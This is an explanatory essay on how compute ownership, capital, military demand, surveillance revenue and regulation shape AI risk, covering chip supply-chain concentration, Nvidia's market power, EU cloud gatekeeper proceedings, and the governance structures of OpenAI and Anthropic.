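# How computing power, capital, military demand and surveillance shape the risks of AI

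## What the material drivers are and how they could shape AI risk

The political economy of artificial intelligence is the study of how ownership, money, state power and law affect the development and use of AI. Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them, a lot of electricity, and investors willing to pay for all this long before the model earns anything. Few organisations can assemble all of these. Some researchers who study AI risk therefore ask whether the people who control these resources also influence how dangerous the systems are. AI risk here means the harm that AI could do through accidents, misuse or its wider effects on society.

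The five most important material drivers are computing power, capital, demand from armies and other state bodies, revenue from surveillance, and differences in the law. They are "material" because they concern resources, customers and legal constraints rather than the ideas of engineers or the mathematics of the models.

### The five conditions

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Hyperscalers are the largest data-centre operators; the ones relevant here are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Google is a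 hyperscaler and, through Google DeepMind, also a frontier developer.

AI developers need capital to pay for compute. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. A developer that does not own enough of these can sign a compute commitment, which is a contract to buy capacity over several years. It often has to pay even if it does not use the capacity. A company with large fixed costs may have more reason than others to release products quickly.

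State demand covers what armies, police forces and intelligence agencies buy, and what they would buy if a rival did. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought that his country would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. This kind of demand depends on what rivals do, so no government can end it alone.

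A surveillance-based business model earns revenue from data about people's behaviour, chiefly by targeting advertising or selling monitoring tools. Regulatory asymmetry, the last of the five, is a difference in the rules that bind comparable AI systems or actors, based on location, size, or civilian or military use. It is not obvious in advance who benefits, because a rule for large developers may restrain them or keep newcomers out. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* warns of the second outcome, arguing that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, and that the resulting guardrails "double as moats".

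### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on this subject often make three claims without distinguishing them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), for example, treats infrastructure as determining what developers can build, who can build it and on what terms anyone can deploy it.

One claim, about selection, is that material conditions influence which systems companies build and in what form they release them. Meta gave away Llama as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains that this did not undercut Meta's main source of revenue, which was advertising on its social media platforms.

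Another claim is that material conditions affect who can direct an AI system, withhold it or profit from it. Even companies that manage to enter the AI market depend on the big technology firms' cloud and computing infrastructure, according to AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report* (2025).

The remaining claim is that material conditions affect how things go wrong and how far the damage spreads. In an example from the AI Now Institute, if banks, hospitals and schools all use the same cloud provider, one outage could hit all of them together.

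Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. Elon Musk founded the developer xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three in a popular ranking. Korinek and Vipra take this to suggest that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. Money therefore mattered to who could compete, but this does not show that the source of the money changed the model, and Grok-2 in fact performed much like its rivals. Conversely, a law could force every developer to add the same safeguard without changing who controls the industry.

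Power concentration is the gathering of economic, political or military control by a few people or groups. It falls mainly under the claim about control, though some theories treat an extreme concentration of power as a catastrophe in itself.

### What the existing research tries to explain

The broadest claims come from the critical political economy of AI. One example is *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration in technology. The report describes AI as "constituted" by the logics of a few dominant firms, meaning that these firms did more than take over an existing field. It argues that once researchers believe bigger models are better and treat the amount of data and compute as a proxy for performance, the firms that own the data and compute have the advantage. Those firms also employ the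 people who can use these resources and own the routes to paying customers. Their laboratories then dominate the main machine learning conferences, which steers further research the same way.

Meredith Whittaker, now at the Signal Foundation, made much of this case earlier in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came primarily from concentrated data and compute, not from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Dependence on those resources, in her view, gives companies influence over the direction of AI and over the universities that want to study it. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished some dissenters. This influence matters for risk mainly because it affects who can check a developer's work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that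 a university group without industrial-scale compute can study small models or efficient methods but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier system.

The order of events weakens the argument about selection. By AI Now Institute's own account, it became apparent around 2012 that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and compute, and the technology giants then moved quickly to strengthen their position. This technical discovery suited the firms' incentives, but it would have done so whether or not they had any part in making bigger models the standard approach.

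Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, asks how technology changes when companies make their money from predictions about people. Her central concept is behavioural surplus, the data that a search engine or social network collects about its users beyond what it needs to improve the service. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that companies use machine intelligence to turn this surplus into predictions of behaviour, which they sell to business customers, the first of which were Google's advertisers. In her account, competition then pushes companies to predict better, and the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, so they learn to "tune, herd, and condition" their users, as she told the Harvard Gazette in *High tech is watching you* (2019). If she is right, selling predictions rewards companies for building systems that watch and steer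 people.

Zuboff denies that digital technology made any of this necessary. In the same interview, she attributed the business model's survival partly to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which turned Washington's attention to gathering information while members of Congress were discussing privacy bills. She said some of those bills might well have outlawed practices that later became routine. Her account is a good example of law and state demand together shaping a business model, although it rests on a guess about the effects of bills that Congress never passed.

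Economists of market structure ask narrower questions. Korinek and Vipra study how many companies the market for large AI models can support and whether the winners will extend their power into neighbouring markets. They expect costs that favour large producers to push the industry towards concentration, but their own findings show that this push can be unsteady. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first version of the work, described OpenAI as the clear leader because of GPT-4. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. This research bears mostly on control and explains less about why developers build one kind of system rather than another.

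The claim about failure comes mainly from the idea of structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea because the usual division into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, either an engineer's mistake or someone's abuse of the tool. They ask instead whether the danger would remain about the same if that one person had behaved differently. If so, the cause lies further back, much as the steepness of a slope explains an avalanche better than the last disturbance does.

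They distinguish two directions of influence. AI can change the structure. For instance, it could make an enemy's nuclear forces easier to track, which would give even a defensively minded state a reason to strike early in a crisis. Structure can also change AI. Their example is an Uber self-driving car that hit and killed a pedestrian in early 2018 because of a fault that came as much from career and market pressures as from engineering. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

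The same example shows a problem with the concept of structural risk, because the crash could also correctly be called an accident or recklessness. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that the category overlaps with accidents and misuse, and that its boundaries become vague if it includes only risks in which structural causes are especially important. It seems better to treat structure as one of several causes of a failure than to sort failures into mutually exclusive categories.

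### The rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that technical facts and user demand determine what companies build, regardless of who owns the inputs. If so, other owners would have built much the same models at about the same time.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and unavoidable economic incentives fix the rough course of technology, and that people can delay it but not redirect it. They run Mechanize, a company that works towards automating whole jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Part of their evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same invention independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly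 identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact with each other also converged. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, they found irrigation, currency and a concept of zero. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The technical premise also has support outside Mechanize. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that performance keeps growing "somewhat predictably" with the compute and data that developers invest. If so, any company with enough of both should develop AI along roughly the same path.

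Figures from late 2024 fit this quite well. In the ranking that Korinek and Vipra use, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the votes determine each model's score. A model whose score is Δ points higher than another's wins a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). OpenAI's best model had 1340 points and Google DeepMind's had 1303, so OpenAI's had a 55.3% chance of winning. Anthropic's model, in fourth place, was only 54 points behind the leader. A non-profit was at the top of OpenAI's structure, Alphabet owned Google DeepMind, Musk had founded xAI, and Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. Their models performed nearly equally well despite these differences in ownership, which counts against any strong claim about selection. However, the votes measure only which answers people prefer, not what data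 a company collects, what safety measures it takes or who can shut its model down.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answers Mechanize directly in *Technocalvinism*. He writes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, that subsidies kept renewable energy alive until it could compete with fossil fuels, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. His more damaging charge is that nobody could refute the Mechanize position, since its defenders can always say that a technology people held back offered no decisive advantage.

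Survey responses are evidence against user demand as an explanation, but they don't rule it out. Zuboff told Harvard Gazette that internet users reject surveillance practices in every survey once they learn about them, which would mean companies built the systems despite their users' wishes. But people may still use services whose practices they reject in surveys.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Barnett and colleagues rely on Nvidia's revenue, which is what customers paid for chips, and they themselves list economic incentives among the forces that fix technology's course. They deny that it matters much whose money it is or which law applies, but they allow that governments may delay a technology or regulate its use. That is a large concession for someone worried about risk, because a few years' delay, or a different company in the lead, could change which safeguards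 exist when a dangerous capability arrives, even if its arrival can't be prevented.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The two explanations lead to different predictions when conditions change but technical knowledge stays about the same. For example, a developer might lose an investor, gain an army as a customer or come under a new law. If material conditions matter, the system, who controls it or the safety measures around it should then change. If technical facts and user demand determine the outcome, the developer should carry on much as before, or a competitor should soon offer what the developer has stopped offering. The test in any particular case is whether a change in money, demand or law preceded and plausibly caused a change in the system, its control or its safety measures.

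The order of events matters because a model that works well itself attracts money, customers and the attention of legislators. A single decision can also have several causes. Meta could easily afford to give Llama away because of its advertising income, but Korinek and Vipra give a further reason: Meta had started late. Its first Llama model was clearly below the frontier in February 2023, and free release was the only way for it to matter in the market. To separate the two reasons, one would have to look at what Meta did after it caught up, while it still had its advertising income.

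A case counts against the material explanation if money or law changed but nothing else did. The best evidence for the explanation is a record of why people acted, such as investigators obtained from Uber. Without such a record, it helps to compare the developer with a second one that had similar technology but faced no such change in money or law. If the second developer kept its system and safeguards as they were, technical progress alone is less likely to explain what the first developer did.

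## Who owns AI chips and computing capacity

A chip that trains AI models passes through several industries before a developer can use it. A dozen companies compete at one step, but another step has a single supplier, so a company that owns many chips can still depend on others for the next generation.

### From the lithography machine to the developer

Chipmakers print the circuits of advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, lithography machines that project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Air and glass absorb light of such a short wavelength, so the scanner directs it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these scanners. It needed about two decades to turn the idea into a product, and it buys essential parts from specialists such as the German optics firm Zeiss. A new competitor would have to match the specialists' skills as well as ASML's.

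Chip factories use the scanners to make processors. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel are the main companies with factories at or near the leading edge, and TSMC is well ahead in chips for AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge production at 92%, though one source for this figure is a report from 2021. A new factory costs well over ten billion dollars. Its early wafers also contain many defective chips, and the proportion that work rises with practice, so an entrant loses money while learning what TSMC learned years ago.

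An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. A fourth supplier would have to build costly factories and convince chip designers that its stacks work reliably with their processors. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC does about 90% of this work too.

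Nvidia, the best-known AI chip company, designs chips but owns no chip factories. Like AMD, Google and Amazon, it pays other companies to make the chips it designs. This makes it cheaper to start designing chips than to start making them. Nvidia's main protection from competitors is software, because programmers have written code for its chips since the late 2000s and moving that code to another company's chips takes work. Google avoided this problem by designing its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for its own programmers first.

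Companies need data centres and electricity to run AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the cloud infrastructure market, and many smaller companies share the rest. A newcomer with enough money may still have to wait for power. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Demand for electricity has grown over the same period. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

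Developers are at the end of the chain. Entry is expensive there too, but a newcomer with enough money can manage it, as xAI did. EUV scanners have only one maker, and xAI could not have secured an alternative supplier at any price.

### Concentration along the chain

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, compares these industries on a single scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000:

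H = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is supplier i's share of the market, expressed as a fraction. The index is 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market and 2,500 when four suppliers have equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value. US competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The shares come from official statistics, trade bodies and market researchers. Each figure has a label for its reliability, from "measured" for official counts down to "proxy" for a stand-in, such as cloud revenue in place of installed chips. Some sources lump small suppliers together. Akimitsu counts these in the market total but does not square their combined share, so the index is a minimum. These are the main results, as of July 2026:

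| Step | Largest share | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

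Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest among AI models and cloud providers, which competition authorities watch most closely, and severe among the physical inputs, where those authorities have the least reach. A merger review cannot create a competitor to ASML or open a refinery in another country. Governments that want to change those markets have to use export controls, subsidies or stockpiles.

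Gallium, a metal that some chips need, shows how such a position can do harm. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. The higher price hardly matters to chipmakers. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add about a tenth of one percent to that cost. The danger is that the supply stops, because chipmakers cannot make these chips without gallium.

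The paper also argues that people created this concentration and could undo it. Many countries refine alumina, which yields gallium as a by-product, but Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but has only 32% of the reserves. Rebuilding capacity elsewhere would take years, and private companies have little reason to try while the established producer can undercut them.

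The pattern is less regular than Akimitsu's summary suggests. The index peaks at lithography, in the middle of the chain, while copper mining, near the far end, scores only 1,206, which is less than cloud computing. For copper, graphite, cobalt and rare earths, mining is less concentrated than refining. The table also mixes companies with countries. It lists China as producing 99% of gallium but doesn't show how many Chinese companies compete to produce it. China's share does matter, however, if its government can stop them all from exporting.

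The figure for models is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to the models they choose. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of its activity in July 2026. Its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so the figure of 1,150 could greatly understate how concentrated model use is overall. The findings on ASML and TSMC do not depend on this figure.

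### Who owns the finished chips

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

To estimate who owns AI chips, Epoch AI first works out how many each maker sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has stated several times that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much comes from each. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the buyers' capital expenditure. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but if that share had stayed constant, Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its fast-growing budget on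 Nvidia chips in 2025. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the figure to about 13%. It counts Google's and Amazon's own chips as belonging to those companies. Finally, it converts all the chip counts into H100-equivalents, using the maximum number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second.

This method leaves room for error. A chip's maximum speed is a poor guide to its value when memory or software limits its performance. The dataset has gaps, particularly before 2023, and the comparison starts in 2024 because Epoch AI has tracked Google's TPUs only since 2023. The split among Nvidia's customers is partly a matter of judgement. The trend may also be weakening. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that the hyperscalers' share fell to slightly over 50%.

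Google is the largest owner of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the leading US hyperscalers. That estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which are affected by US export controls.

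The hyperscalers can buy on this scale because their other businesses are so profitable. In 2025 Microsoft's capital expenditure was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, while Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent more than any of them, but a large part went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast that AI capital expenditure worldwide would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. By then the hyperscalers leading the expansion were spending most of their operating profits on capital expenditure, so even they could not keep increasing it at this pace for long.

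### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Some of these suppliers also own shares in the AI companies that rent from them. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's frontier AI division, belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but they must share those chips with advertising, recommendation systems and, at Google, paying cloud customers.

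Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each developer used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
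| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electrical power, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can only guess how their parent companies divide the chips. Google owns far more compute than OpenAI uses, but it is unclear whether Google or OpenAI had more for its frontier models.

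In May 2026, Epoch AI concluded that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, but warned that the estimate was tentative. Their share depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The medians in the table add up to roughly 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million and 51% of 12 million, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. The remaining capacity runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for images or biology, among other things.

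The developers' share may not stay this low. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is 20% × (4/3)ᵗ, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips.

Renting also makes ownership a less reliable sign of who controls the chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. But an owner can still refuse to renew a lease or favour its own models when capacity is short, and a tenant that needs a million chips has few alternatives.

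### Why size is an advantage

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards concentration to the high fixed cost of pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. A developer pays this cost once, however many people use the model, so the average cost of an answer falls as use grows. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per answer to run, the average cost is 11 cents when it gives 10 billion answers and two cents when it gives 100 billion. A smaller competitor with an equally good model would lose money at a price that just covers the larger developer's costs.

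These are economies of scale. AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, which arise when one company can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. A single pre-trained model can power a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine, so each additional product costs only what it takes to adapt the model. If strong enough, the two effects could create a natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of the study it published, adds that developers will have growing incentives to integrate with their chip and data suppliers and with companies that sell consumer products using AI. Google already does most of this within one company.

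Serving users can still be expensive overall, even when the marginal cost is low. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. Press reports put its spending on cloud compute that year at $16 billion, so answering users may have cost about $8 billion. More users spread the cost of research over a larger base but increase the cost of inference.

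Scale also doesn't protect a developer from rivals with similar models. Each can undercut the others until the price covers little more than the cost of producing an answer, which leaves little to pay for training. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and the wiki article *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* describes the pricing in Korinek and Vipra's evidence as close to it. High fixed costs can therefore coexist with fierce competition as long as investors cover the losses.

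### How much market power Nvidia has

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed the chips that provide about 65% of the world's AI computing power, and Google about 18%. Those two shares contribute 65² + 18² = 4,549 points to the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. The remaining 17% would add almost nothing if it were split among a great many tiny designers, and 17² = 289 points if it all belonged to one company. The index therefore lies between 4,549 and 4,838, about as concentrated as a market with two equal suppliers and far above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

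The result depends on whether Google's TPUs count as part of the market. Google designed them mainly for its own data centres, so a company that wanted to buy chips could not just order them. Without them, Nvidia's share rises to 79% and the index to at least 6,280. The argument for including them is that Google rents TPUs out through its cloud, and Broadcom, which supplies them, plans to sell some directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

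Even if the market is defined correctly, the index measures only how unequal the shares are. It doesn't measure market power, the ability to keep prices high without losing customers, which also depends on how easily competitors can enter and how hard buyers can bargain. Nvidia's largest customers are in a strong position to bargain because five companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that they pay less per chip than the average buyer. The index also treats Nvidia and Google as independent alternatives, although both rely on TSMC and the same few memory makers, so switching from one to the other gives a customer no more protection against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan.

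Leading developers can do without much of Nvidia's hardware, which is the best evidence against its dominance. Epoch AI notes that Google's TPUs make it the largest owner of compute. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one campus in Indiana, or around 40% of Anthropic's estimated total compute. If Nvidia raised its prices far enough, these buyers could switch to other chips, but few others could afford to design their own.

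Nvidia's share has fallen most visibly in China, where Huawei overtook it in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power. This happened because official Nvidia exports paused after the US tightened controls, so it is poor evidence of ordinary competition. Worldwide, any decline is harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, while the total newly installed was 2.7 times as much.

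The evidence from prices is also mixed. AI chips have historically offered about 30% more performance per dollar each year, an improvement that a monopolist under no pressure might not have provided. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the largest buyers want more compute than the industry can supply, it stays expensive even as the technology improves.

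### The European Union's proceedings on cloud computing

The European Commission has focused on the cloud companies, which are easier for a competition authority to regulate than ASML's monopoly or Nvidia's designs. It is using the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Gatekeepers must let customers take their data elsewhere and make their services work with competitors' services, and the DMA limits how far they may favour their own products.

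In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets*, 2025). Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds for a gatekeeper, but the Commission may still name a company a gatekeeper after examining its position in the market. In a third investigation, the Commission is examining whether the law's existing duties suit cloud computing.

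On 25 June 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure both qualify. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their long-standing lead, their investments and the high cost of switching to another provider. The Commission also sees AI as part of the problem, because customers increasingly choose a cloud for its AI tools and partnerships, and AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the resulting demand within their own systems. This is close to the economies of scope that Korinek and Vipra describe.

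AWS has 30% of the European cloud market and Azure has 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon replies that competition in Europe is healthy and that the new duties would overlap with existing rules. Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring Google Cloud, which has 14% of the world market. Microsoft's objection is reasonable for AI, since Google owns more AI compute than either company under investigation.

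The Commission had planned to decide in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), but the decision was still pending on 30 November. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter who expected a decision within weeks and said that AWS and Azure would also face unspecified new conditions. If the Commission confirms its view, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. AI developers could then find it easier to move work between clouds, although the same few companies would still own most of the chips.

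## How OpenAI and Anthropic are financed and who controls them

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with rules to keep investors from taking control. OpenAI's founders put a non-profit in charge, and Anthropic's gave a trust with no financial stake the right to choose directors. These rules determine who has the votes, but a company with enormous bills may still be unable to ignore its investors.

### OpenAI's change from non-profit to public benefit corporation

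OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Donors gave it roughly $130 million in its first years, far too little to pay for the compute that large models need. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could take money from investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

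In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the board could do this because its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, then campaigned for his return. He was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had voted against him kept a seat. The investors had no power to appoint directors, but they had influence because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him.

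OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, it decided that the non-profit would keep control. In October 2025, holders exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, while Microsoft received about 27% and employees and other investors 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. New share sales reduce all these percentages, but they don't affect the foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

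The deal preserved some powers over safety because the Delaware attorney general made them a condition of not opposing it. Directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and can observe the company's board without being a member.

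The main weakness of this arrangement is that the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, including Altman. People who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves. The attorney general asked for at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, but two people cannot outvote the others. The foundation has more legal power than any investor and can dismiss the company's directors, but few of its own directors are independent enough to use that power.

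### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI. According to TIME, when worried customers asked in 2023 whether OpenAI's crisis could also happen at Anthropic, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation with shareholders from the start, and its founders added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of the directors.

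On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
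| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other shareholders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders cast their 50.1% as a block through Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote in it, so four founders can decide any ordinary issue, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out. A founder can sell or give away 98% of their stock at the IPO before losing that vote. All other shareholders together have 49.9%, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that they cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

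The trust has no say in general votes, but it elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, even once it appointed most of the board (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). But the directors it elects could vote to replace Amodei, and the trust could replace directors who refused. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought that a crisis like OpenAI's remained possible at Anthropic.

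According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, Anthropic announced only in April 2026 that directors the trust had appointed had become the majority of the board. By October one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive breaks ties under the charter that applied before the listing. So while the seat was empty, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control.

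Shareholders can also overrule the trust in some circumstances. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public, and loops found no such override in the charter before the IPO. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that after the changes for the IPO, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

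Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has lapsed, its directors will serve three-year terms, and only about a third will face election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider who bought a majority of the voting shares would so need more than one election to replace most of the board. Even then, the directors would have to follow the rules about Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

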